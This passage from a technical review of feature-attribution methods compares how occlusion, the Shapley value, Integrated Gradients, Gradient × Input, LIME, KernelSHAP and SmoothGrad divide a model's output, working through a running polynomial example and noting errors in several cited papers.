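I(κ) = 1/(κ₁!·…·κ_d!) · D^κ f(x′) · (x₁ − x′₁)^κ₁ · … · (x_d − x′_d)^κ_d,

where D^κ f(x′) is the derivative of f at the baseline, taken κⱼ times with respect to each xⱼ.

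In the running example, only two terms are nonzero. For κ = (0, 1), the derivative is 1 and the distance is 1, so I(κ) = 1. For κ = (2, 1), the derivative is 2, the factorial factor is 1/2, and the distance factor is 2²·1 = 4, so I(κ) = 4.

A term involves the features whose power is above zero. A term that involves only one feature is an independent effect of that feature. A term that involves several is an interaction effect, and it behaves like a logical AND. For example, if a face-recognition model has a term that involves an eye, the nose and the mouth, replacing any one of them with its baseline value makes one factor zero, so the whole term becomes zero.

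Adding up all the terms that involve exactly the features in a set S gives the joint effect J(S). For a single feature i, the same sum gives its separate effect ψ(i). The output is then

f(x) = f(x′) + Σ over features of ψ(i) + Σ over sets of two or more of J(S).

J(S) also has a formula without derivatives. The Harsanyi dividend, from a 1963 paper on bargaining by the economist John Harsanyi, measures what a group achieves beyond what all its subgroups achieve:

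H(S) = Σ over all T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where v is the value function that sets absent features to the baseline. Mathematicians call the step from v to H the Möbius transform. For the two features of the running example it gives 5 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 4, the same as the Taylor term.

Deng and colleagues prove that H(S) = J(S) for every set S of two or more features. When the features outside T are at their baseline values, every term that involves one of them contains a zero factor, so v(T) equals f(x′) plus the effects of all the sets within T. The Harsanyi dividends are the only numbers that add up this way for every T, so the joint effects must equal them. The dividends are also the coefficients of Owen's multilinear extension, which in the running example was z₂ + 4·z₁·z₂.

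### How each method shares a joint effect

Occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all assign a feature its full separate effect, but they differ in how they attribute terms that involve several features.

Occlusion gives each term's full value to every feature in it. Setting xᵢ to its baseline removes all the terms that involve xᵢ and leaves the others unchanged, so the drop in output is the sum of the removed terms. In the running example, x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets 1 + 4 = 5.

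The Shapley value gives each member of S an equal share, 1/|S|, of the term. When features are added one at a time, the term stays at zero until the last member of S is added, and that member is credited with the whole term. Each member comes last in the same number of orders, so the shares are equal. Therefore x₁ gets 2, and x₂ gets 1 + 2 = 3.

Integrated Gradients gives feature i the share κᵢ/k of the term I(κ), where k = κ₁ + … + κ_d is the term's total degree. At a fraction α of the way from baseline to input, the term's derivative with respect to xᵢ, multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is κᵢ·α^(k−1)·I(κ). The average of α^(k−1) over α from 0 to 1 is 1/k, which gives the share κᵢ/k. With κ = (2, 1), the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so x₁ gets 8/3 and x₂ gets 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

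These weights also explain why the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide (x₁ + x₂)³ differently at (5, 1) in Sundararajan and Najmi's comparison. The cube expands into x₁³ + 3·x₁²·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂² + x₂³, which is 125 + 75 + 15 + 1 at this point. Both methods give 125 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The Shapley value splits each of the two middle terms equally, so x₁ gets 170 in total. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, for a total of 180.

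Deng and colleagues illustrate the weights with a toy model that recognises a study room by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the book's Shapley value is 3 + 2/3, and its occlusion score is 3 + 2 = 5. An overview diagram in the paper appears to reverse the two methods' weights, giving occlusion half of a two-feature effect and the Shapley value all of it. The theorems, the study-room example and direct calculation all agree with the weights above.

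### The weight behind Gradient × Input

For Gradient × Input, Deng and colleagues state that the score of a feature is a single first-order term, and conclude that the method ignores all higher-order terms. Their proof, however, expands the model around the input x and not around the baseline:

f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

The approximation is valid, but the other methods distribute different terms among the inputs. In the running example, the first-order terms around the baseline are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, while Gradient × Input gives 8 and 5.

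The weight in the shared expansion is easy to derive. With a baseline of zero, differentiating a term with respect to xᵢ brings down a factor κᵢ and lowers the power of xᵢ by one. Multiplying by xᵢ restores the power. Therefore

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over all κ of κᵢ · I(κ).

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) derive the same weight and extend it to other baselines by multiplying the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the running example, x₁ gets 2·4 = 8, and x₂ gets 1·1 + 1·4 = 5.

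| Method | Weight on a joint term | x₁ gets, of the 4 | x₂ gets, of the 4 | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 4 | 4 | (4, 5) |
| Shapley value | 1 / number of features in the term | 2 | 2 | (2, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | κᵢ / total degree | 8/3 | 4/3 | (8/3, 7/3) |
| Gradient × Input | κᵢ | 8 | 4 | (8, 5) |

Gradient × Input fails completeness because its weights, summed over the features, count each term as many times as its total degree. The term x₂ counts once and the term x₁²·x₂ counts three times, so the attributions sum to 1 + 12 = 13 instead of 5. The sum is right only when every term has degree one, as in a linear model, or when the errors happen to cancel.

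The weight κᵢ is at least 1 for any term that involves xᵢ, but the score can still be too small because terms can have opposite signs. For example, at x = 1, f(x) = 2x − x² has terms 2 and −1 and an output of 1. Gradient × Input doubles only the second term and returns 2 − 2 = 0. This is the same flat-gradient failure as with 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In the Taylor series, it occurs because the negative higher-order terms cancel the positive ones.

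### Three principles of fair sharing

Deng and colleagues use their framework both to describe methods and to judge them against three principles they propose. First, the terms that a method divides among features should explain nearly all of the output (low approximation error). Second, no feature should receive part of a term that does not involve it. Third, the shares of each term should add up to exactly that term (complete allocation), which is the completeness property applied term by term.

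By their assessment, six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines), DeepSHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT pass scores backwards through a network, and the theorems for them cover one layer at a time.

Occlusion violates complete allocation because it counts every joint effect once for each feature involved. Occlusion by patches does the same, and it also gives each pixel the effects of the other pixels in its patch. If x₁ and x₂ formed one patch in the running example, both would score 5, and x₁ would get credit for the term x₂.

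In their table, Gradient × Input violates only the principle of low approximation error. This result depends on using the expansion around x. In the shared expansion, the method includes terms of every order, but its shares of a term add up to the term's total degree, so it violates complete allocation, as occlusion does.

None of the principles concerns the choice of baseline, although every term depends on it. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, 2021), which covered seven methods, included unbiased baseline selection where the later list has complete allocation. In the running example, moving the baseline to (1, 0) raises the separate effect of x₂ from 1 to 2. The joint effect falls from 4 to 3 and is now split into a term of 2 with κ = (1, 1) and a term of 1 with κ = (2, 1). Because of these changes in the terms, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients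 now rank the features in the same order, even though their sharing rules are the same as before.

The principles also do not decide between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy all three but rank the features of the running example in opposite orders. Deng and colleagues do not claim that a method satisfying the principles is ideal. They suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better, arguing that Integrated Gradients tends to favour pixels with large values, such as white ones. Their theorem supports this only in part. The share of a single term that Integrated Gradients assigns to a pixel depends on the power κᵢ, not on the pixel's brightness, so it splits x₁·x₂ evenly however bright either pixel is. Brightness matters when a model has several terms, as in (x₁ + x₂)³, because a brighter x₁ enlarges the terms in which x₁ has a high power.

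### Synergy functions

The output can be split into separate and joint effects without a Taylor series. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) treat the Harsanyi dividend of a set S as a function of the input x, which they call the synergy function of S. For the model a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁·x₂² with a zero baseline, the synergy functions of x₁ alone and x₂ alone are b·x₁² and c·sin x₂, and that of the pair is d·x₁·x₂². A synergy function depends only on the features in its set, and it is zero whenever one of them is at its baseline.

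Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only way to score all sets of features under four conditions:

- The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- A set scores zero if it contains a feature that the model ignores.
- A set scores zero if varying its features has no effect while all the others stay at the baseline.
- If one function gives a set a score of zero, adding it to another function leaves that set's score unchanged.

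The theorem covers any function, smooth or not. It leaves open how to divide each synergy among its members, and methods that use only outputs do this differently from methods that use gradients.

The Shapley value is the only linear attribution method that divides every synergy equally. (A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each.) The Shapley value uses only the size of each joint effect, while gradient methods also use the powers of the inputs. The running example and its multilinear extension have the same separate and joint effects, but Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input both score them differently. Gradient × Input gives (8, 5) for the model and (4, 5) for the extension.

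For this reason, one of the formulas in Deng and colleagues is too coarse. They write a feature's score both as a weighted sum of individual Taylor terms and as a weighted sum of the joint effects J(S). The version with J(S) can fail for Integrated Gradients. For example, the two terms of x₁²·x₂ − x₁·x₂² cancel at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, so the joint effect and both Shapley values are 0. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and x₂ a score of −1/3, but a joint effect of 0 multiplied by any weight is still 0. The version with individual terms gives the correct scores.

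Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider linear attribution methods whose scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations of a model converge to their scores for the model itself. They show that such a method's scores for single products of powers, such as x₁²·x₂, determine its scores for every analytic function (one with a convergent Taylor series). Integrated Gradients is the only such method that divides each product's score among the inputs in proportion to their powers.

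The result also weakens the claim that a common form shows the fourteen methods to be closely related. Any method that meets these two conditions is a weighted sum of Taylor terms if the weights may depend on the input, so the useful information is in the weights. Even saliency, which does not divide up the output, has this form with weights κᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In the running example, these weights give (2/2)·4 = 4 for x₁ and 1 + 4 = 5 for x₂, which are the correct gradients.

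For a function such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an uneven division of the output much more equitable than equal shares. At (2, 2) with a zero baseline, the Shapley value credits each feature with half of the output, whereas Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with 100/101 of it. But the powers depend on how the data is encoded, so the uneven division is attractive only if the scale of x₁ is meaningful. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing by context.

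### Networks without a Taylor series

Many neural networks use ReLU, which has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Taylor series at a baseline away from any kink describes only the linear piece that contains the baseline.

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), again with baseline (−1, 0) and input (0, 3), the output rises from 0 to 3, but every Taylor term is zero because the function is flat around the baseline. The Harsanyi dividends still exist. The outputs at the four combinations of baseline and input values give separate effects of 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and a joint effect of 1. Occlusion and the Shapley value assign these effects to the inputs as usual. Integrated Gradients gives three quarters of the joint effect to x₁ and one quarter to x₂, but there are no powers κ from which to calculate those shares.

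Deng and colleagues propose studying a network with softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU, to gain insight into the ReLU version. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same substitution and note that softplus can approximate ReLU as closely as desired. Smoothness is not enough, however, because a Taylor series may converge only near the point of expansion. The series for the standard softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), around z = −1 converges only within a distance of about 3.3, but in the example above, z = x₁ + x₂ goes from −1 to 3, a distance of 4. For a sharper softplus, the series converges over an even shorter distance, which approaches 1, the distance from −1 to ReLU's kink at 0, as the softplus approaches ReLU.

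Other polynomials can still approximate a smooth function and its gradients over the whole range, and their Integrated Gradients scores then approach those of the function. So the rule for sharing products of powers still determines the result, but the model no longer has a single definite list of terms to which the rule applies.

Deng and colleagues avoided both difficulties when they checked their formulas numerically. They trained networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth, on images of handwritten digits, and used the input plus random noise as the baseline. With only first- and second-order terms, they reproduced the scores of seven methods with average errors of at most 2.7 per cent. The error for Gradient × Input was exactly zero, as expected, because its formula restates the method's definition.

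Gradient × Input can also satisfy completeness on ReLU networks that are far from linear, contrary to what the degree count suggests. If a network has no bias terms (constants added in each layer), doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then the same all along the line from zero to the input, provided the input does not lie on a kink. Gradient × Input therefore equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and satisfies completeness. Kinks can also make Integrated Gradients undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the whole path runs along the kink.

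### Pure, partial and full effects

Statisticians use a similar decomposition called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which Fumagalli and colleagues trace to Hoeffding's 1948 work. It writes a model as a sum of functions, one for each set of features. The function for a set S is the model's output with all other features removed, minus the functions for the smaller sets within S. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that these functions equal ψ(i) and J(S) at the input if removing a feature means setting it to its baseline and the model equals its Taylor series. Removing features by averaging over the data gives different values.

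They then distinguish three levels at which a feature's score can include joint effects:

- The pure effect leaves them out and equals ψ(i), the change when feature i alone moves from its baseline to its input value.
- The partial effect includes a share of each joint effect, and for single features they define it as the Shapley value.
- The full effect includes every joint effect that involves the feature, as occlusion does.

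In the running example, the pure effects are (0, 1), the partial effects (2, 3) and the full effects (4, 5).

Fumagalli and colleagues place Integrated Gradients among the partial effects because it gives each feature a share of the joint terms. They describe Gradient × Input as "more than full" because of the weight κᵢ. When a feature appears only to the first power, its Gradient × Input score equals the full effect, so Gradient × Input and occlusion both give x₂ a score of 5. The three levels do not distinguish equal shares from shares by power, and Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that some gradient methods work at a finer level than their framework describes.

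A feature's score can change sign between its pure, partial and full effects. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a language model trained to rate film reviews from −1 to 1. It rated "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81, compared with 0.54 when every word was masked. The word "but" had a negative pure effect because it lowered the rating by itself. Its partial and full effects were positive because it had strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

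The levels also apply to the variance of a model's predictions across a whole data set. In a model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on that variance but a strong full effect, because it interacted with latitude and longitude.

### Scores for sets of features

An explanation can also report joint effects instead of dividing them among features. Because d features form 2ᵈ sets, practical methods report effects only for sets up to some size, often pairs, and must divide the effects of larger sets among these. They can again do so equally or according to the features' powers. For the term x₁²·x₂·x₃², the Shapley–Taylor index gives each of the three pairs one third. Sum of Powers, introduced by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, gives 4/10 to the pair x₁ and x₃, and 3/10 to each of the other pairs.

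Integrated Hessians, which scores pairs of features by applying Integrated Gradients twice, assigns only 4/9 of the joint term in the running example to the pair. It assigns another 4/9 to x₁ alone and 1/9 to x₂ alone, although neither feature produces any of the term without the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct this by taking the effects of single features and pairs directly from the synergy functions and applying Integrated Hessians only to what is left. The pair then receives all 4 units.

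## Proofs that treat explanations as local approximations of the model

Saliency takes its scores from a linear approximation of the model at a single input. Other methods fit an approximation over a wider region. They alter the input many times and run the model on each altered copy. They then fit a simple, usually linear, model to the results and use its coefficients as the attributions. This view also covers SmoothGrad, which has no baseline and therefore no path to integrate along.

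### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME describes an input by a mask z, a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the input are present. The parts can be words in a text, or patches of similar pixels called super-pixels. LIME draws masks at random, builds the matching inputs x_z by deleting words or greying out patches, and looks for the weights wᵢ and intercept b that minimise

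Σ over sampled masks of π(z) · [f(x_z) − b − Σ wᵢ·zᵢ]².

The kernel π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less weight to altered inputs at a greater distance D from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. To keep the explanation short, LIME first picks a limited number of features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. They also note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", masking patches cannot explain the label, because the tone does not belong to any patch.

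In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + x₁²·x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the masks (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 5. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) proves that if D² is the number of masked features, the weighted fit is equivalent to an unweighted fit in which each feature is present independently with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). With an intercept and no penalty on the weights, each coefficient is the average amount its feature adds to the output. The feature x₁ adds 4 if x₂ is present and nothing otherwise, so its score is 4p. The feature x₂ adds 5 if x₁ is present and 1 otherwise, so its score is 1 + 4p.

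These scores are the derivatives of Owen's multilinear extension, z₂ + 4·z₁·z₂, at the point (p, p). LIME's scores are therefore the gradient at one point on the diagonal, while the Shapley value averages the gradient along the whole diagonal. With a very wide kernel, p is near 1/2 and the scores are close to the Banzhaf value, here (2, 3). With a very narrow kernel, p is near 1 and they are close to the occlusion scores, (4, 5).

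LIME's default kernel width for images, σ = 0.25, is very narrow. Tan and colleagues calculate that with 20 super-pixels, a mask that hides half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Since LIME draws masks uniformly, most of them hide about half the image and get almost no weight. LIME's penalty on large coefficients then dominates and shrinks the scores towards zero. In their ImageNet tests, the top 20 super-pixels from different random seeds had an average Jaccard index (overlap divided by union) of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples.

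Their remedy is to draw the masks with probability p from the start. The number of samples their proof requires then grows as d⁵ instead of exponentially in d, though both are upper bounds. With 128 samples and σ = 0.25, the Jaccard index rose to 0.95. That figure may overstate how well the method works. By the formula for p, each super-pixel is absent from only about one sample in nine million, so nearly every sample would be the intact photograph. A fit to identical images is stable because the images provide no information to distinguish the features. At σ = 0.5, where the masks do hide some super-pixels, the index with 128 samples was 0.60.

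### KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* describes LIME's kernel as a heuristic choice and derives one that makes the regression return Shapley values. For a mask with k of the d features present, the Shapley kernel is

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k)·k·(d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k features. KernelSHAP is the regression with this kernel, squared error and no penalty. With four features, a mask with one or three features present has a weight of 1/4, and a mask with two has a weight of 1/8. LIME, by contrast, gives the most weight to masks that hide the least.

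The Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the empty and full masks, so the linear model must match f exactly at the baseline and at the input. The scores therefore satisfy completeness. In the running example, the two conditions are b = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 5. The masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal weights, so the regression minimises w₁² + (1 − w₂)² subject to those conditions. The solution is (2, 3), which are the Shapley values.

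Regression makes better use of model runs than estimating each Shapley value separately, because every run contributes to all the scores. With many features, KernelSHAP samples masks instead of using all 2ᵈ, so the scores are estimates.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that saliency maps of photographs look noisy. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. When they changed a photograph by an amount too small to see, the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably, although the classifier's label stayed the same. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

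SmoothGradᵢ = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ (a), where a is x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little after 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth. Gaussian noise can push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts its proportion as high as 12.6 per cent.

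In the running example, we add independent noise with variance σ² to each feature. The gradient for x₁ is 2·a₁·a₂, which averages 2·2·1 = 4. The gradient for x₂ is 1 + a₁², which averages 1 + 4 + σ² = 5 + σ². The scores (4, 5 + σ²) approach the saliency scores (4, 5) as the noise shrinks.

### The equivalence of SmoothGrad and continuous LIME

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad, which uses only gradients, has the same expected result as a version of LIME for continuous features, which uses only the model's outputs. This version, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of masking parts of it, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. It needs no kernel, because Gaussian noise already produces more samples near the input than far away, and it has no penalty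 on the linear model's weights.

The theorem gives one formula for both methods:

scores = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where a is the noisy input, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. If the noise is independent with variance σ² in every feature, the score of feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ².

For C-LIME, the formula is the standard regression solution. The best linear fit leaves errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. The covariance of the features with the fitted values, Σw, must therefore equal their covariance with f(a), and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the weights w.

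For SmoothGrad, the formula follows from Stein's lemma, which turns an average gradient under Gaussian noise into a covariance. With one feature, let q be the density of a normal distribution with mean x and variance σ². Its derivative is q′(a) = −(a − x)/σ² · q(a). Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to q:

E[f′(a)] = −∫ f(a)·q′(a) da = E[(a − x)·f(a)]/σ² = cov(a, f(a))/σ².

The same argument works for each feature when there are several.

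The running example confirms the result without using gradients. The noisy input is (2 + e₁, 1 + e₂), so the output is (1 + e₂)·(5 + 4e₁ + e₁²). The output's covariance with e₁ is 4σ², because e₁ and e₁³ average zero and e₁² averages σ². The output's covariance with e₂ is σ²·(5 + σ²). Dividing both by σ² gives the SmoothGrad scores, (4, 5 + σ²).

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it fails for functions with jumps. Suppose a model with one feature outputs 0 below x and 1 above it. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME returns 1/(σ·√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, because larger inputs go with larger outputs. ReLU networks have kinks but no jumps, so the theorem holds for them under mild conditions on their gradients. Only C-LIME gives a useful score for decision trees.

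Adding a penalty of λ times the squared weights changes the C-LIME formula to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where I is the identity matrix. If the noise has variance σ² in every feature, the penalty multiplies all the scores by σ²/(σ² + λ). The ranking stays the same, but with very small noise the scores shrink almost to zero, much as they do in LIME with a narrow kernel.

### Robustness and sample cost

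Averaging over noise also limits how much an explanation can change between similar inputs. Agarwal and colleagues state that if the gradient of f is never longer than G, moving the input by a distance r changes the expected scores by at most G·r/(2σ). This bound is too small. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, so the bound would limit the rate of change to 0.5/σ, but near x = 0 the SmoothGrad score changes at √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. The proof equates the total area between two probability densities with their total variation distance, which is half that area. Correcting this step gives a bound of G·r/σ.

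The corrected bound still doesn't depend on the number of features. Doubling the noise halves the bound, which guarantees more stable scores, but the scores then describe the model over a wider region. The theorem gives no bound for the running example, because the gradient of x₁²·x₂ grows without limit.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected scores but need different numbers of samples to get close to them. To come within ε of the expected scores with probability 1 − δ, SmoothGrad needs a number of samples proportional to (G/ε)²·ln(d/δ), where d is the number of features. When the noise, the input and ε are fixed, the bound for C-LIME is proportional to d·ln(d/δ), which has an extra factor of d.

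The difference makes sense because a gradient contains d numbers and a model output contains one. For a linear model, SmoothGrad is exact after one sample, whereas a regression needs at least d + 1 model runs to determine d weights and an intercept. A gradient takes more computation than a model run, but usually only by a small factor. C-LIME remains useful when only the company that built a model can compute its gradients.

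The proof of the C-LIME bound has a gap because it analyses a regression without an intercept, while the equivalence theorem needs one. In the running example, a fit through the origin with very small noise gives (0.8, 3.4) instead of (4, 5), because the slopes must account for the whole output of 5 and not just local changes. Centring the inputs and outputs first fixes this, and the bound should still depend on d, since there are still d slopes to estimate. The number of samples required by the bound also grows as the noise approaches zero, but in the paper's tests the methods converged faster when the noise was small.

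### One framework for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this connection to eight methods. In their framework, called local function approximation, an explanation is the simple model g that minimises the average loss

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with the noise ξ drawn from a distribution Z.

Designing an explanation requires choosing the class of simple models, the neighbourhood Z, the loss ℓ, and whether to add the noise to the input or multiply the input by it. A valid loss averages zero if and only if f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. All eight methods use linear models for g and differ in the other choices. The table below gives these choices as Han and colleagues list them, with each method's usual scores on the running example.

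| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Usual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | input plus Gaussian noise | gradient matching | (4, 5 + σ²) |
| C-LIME | input plus Gaussian noise | squared error | (4, 5 + σ²) |
| Saliency, with signs | input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | gradient matching | (4, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients | input times a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching | (8/3, 7/3) |
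| Gradient × Input | input times a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | gradient matching | (8, 5) |
| LIME | input with random masks, exponential kernel | squared error | (4p, 1 + 4p) |
| KernelSHAP | input with random masks, Shapley kernel | squared error | (2, 3) |
| Occlusion | input times masks that contain a single 1 | squared error | (4, 5) |

Gradient matching measures the squared distance between the gradients of f and g with respect to the noise. A linear g has the same gradient w everywhere, and the mean is the constant that minimises average squared distance, so the best w is the average gradient of f over the neighbourhood. When the noise is added to the input, this average is SmoothGrad. When the noise multiplies the input, the chain rule introduces a factor of xᵢ, because a small change in ξᵢ changes the feature by xᵢ times that amount. This factor is the "× Input"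 in Gradient × Input and the distance from a zero baseline in Integrated Gradients.

Gradient matching cannot be used with masks because a feature that is either present or absent has no intermediate values over which to differentiate. LIME and KernelSHAP instead compare outputs and find the weights by regression.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree despite their different losses because of Stein's lemma, which applies to Gaussian noise. With other noise, different losses can give different explanations. Along the line used by Integrated Gradients, the output of the running example is α + 4α³. Its average slope for α between 0 and 1 is 5, which is the amount to attribute. A least-squares line through the same outputs has a slope of 4.6, so using squared error would violate completeness.

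The framework excludes some methods that other unifications include. DeepLIFT, which Deng and colleagues wrote as a sum of Taylor terms, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, so its scores can't come from approximating that function alone. The framework also excludes saliency in absolute values, because absolute values can't match the negative weights of a linear model.

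### Model recovery

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem that no single explanation fits well in every neighbourhood, so the choice of neighbourhood matters. To choose among methods, they propose a test called model recovery, which requires the explanation to be f whenever f itself belongs to the class of simple models.

For the investor with capital C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, the methods that add noise (SmoothGrad, saliency and C-LIME) pass the test, returning the coefficients 1.05 and 10. The other five return each coefficient times its feature, which gives $105,000 and $10,000. With a baseline other than zero, the contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the feature and its baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* gives wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) for a linear model with independent features, using each feature's average as the baseline.

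For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that add noise, and for binary data they recommend masking methods. When a binary feature equals 1, its coefficient and its contribution are the same number.

They concede that the failures on continuous data come from how each method's loss is defined. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and the masking methods implicitly compare f at the altered input with g at the noise. If ξ multiplies the first investment by 0.5, f receives 50,000 dollars and g receives 0.5. Giving both functions the altered input would fix the test for linear models, but it would also change the methods. Gradient × Input would become saliency. Integrated Gradients would lose its multiplication by the input and return the average gradients (4/3, 7/3) in the running example, and KernelSHAP would return (1, 3) instead of (2, 3).

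This concession conflicts with the framework's requirement that f and g take the same inputs. Han and colleagues say that LIME's original formulation, with masks for g and continuous inputs for f, "is not true function approximation". By that standard, five of their eight methods do not approximate f on continuous data. In GLIME, the two functions can take different inputs, which avoids the conflict. Another solution is for g to approximate a function of the noise, h(ξ) = f(x₁·ξ₁, …, x_d·ξ_d), instead of f. In the running example, h is ξ₂ + 4·ξ₁²·ξ₂, the same function on the unit cube for which Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions.

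With this repair, all five methods also recover a linear model. The investor's h is 105,000·ξ₁ + 10,000·ξ₂, and those coefficients are the contributions. Model recovery is therefore a poor reason to call SmoothGrad more faithful than Integrated Gradients. The test mainly distinguishes methods that measure sensitivity from those that measure contribution.

A stronger objection to masking is that it tests only two values of each feature. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is zero at both the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so a masking method treats the model as constant, although its slope at the input is −π. Han and colleagues use functions of this kind to show that masking can fail to recover a model even after the change to the loss.

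### How the noise produces the scores

For Integrated Gradients, the table in Han and colleagues specifies a single random number that multiplies the whole input. Differentiating with respect to one number gives one equation, which cannot determine d scores. In the running example, the derivative of α + 4α³ averages 5, so any scores that sum to 5 minimize the loss, and (0, 5) gives the same loss as (8/3, 7/3).

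The proof in their appendix obtains separate scores by making ξ a vector with one coordinate per feature and differentiating with respect to each coordinate. But if the coordinates are independent, the altered inputs fill the whole rectangle between baseline and input instead of staying on the diagonal. The running example then gives 2 for x₁ and 7/3 for x₂. These are not the Integrated Gradients scores, and they sum to 13/3 instead of 5.

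The derivation works if all the coordinates take the same random value but the differentiation treats them separately. The altered inputs then lie on the diagonal, and the loss still compares the gradient in every direction. However, this repair breaks the rule for a valid loss. For example, with the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the function x₁² − x₂² is zero everywhere on the diagonal, so g = 0 agrees with it at every altered input, but the loss for g = 0 is positive. Integrated Gradients returns (1, −1) because its scores depend on how the model behaves just off the diagonal as well as on it.

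The same problem is more severe for plain saliency, whose neighbourhood shrinks to a point. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for any finite sample of inputs, changing a function only in a tiny region around x can make its gradient at x match a chosen explanation without changing its outputs at the sampled inputs. Requiring the gradient to be continuous and bounded doesn't prevent this, because the gradient can still change arbitrarily fast. A gradient at one point therefore need not help predict the model's output at nearby points, as a local approximation should.

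The entry for occlusion has a different fault. A mask with a single 1 keeps one feature and sets all the others to zero, so fitting g to the outputs for these inputs gives the effect of each feature alone. In the running example, those effects are (0, 1), but the occlusion scores are (4, 5). In the appendix, Han and colleagues get the right scores by reversing the mask and fitting g to the drop f(x) − f(x with feature i set to zero). This means g approximates a difference between two outputs instead of the model's output at the altered input.

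With d masks and d weights, that fit is perfect for every model, however nonlinear. The zero loss does not measure how well g approximates the model on other inputs. In the running example, g predicts a drop of 9 when both features are removed, but the actual drop is 5.

Occlusion can be written as an ordinary approximation of f with an intercept and different masks, which give the intact input and the d inputs with one feature removed. In the running example, the linear model −4 + 4·z₁ + 5·z₂ matches the outputs at all three masks: 5 for (1, 1), 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). These masks also dominate LIME when its kernel is very narrow, which is why LIME's scores approach (4, 5) as p approaches 1.

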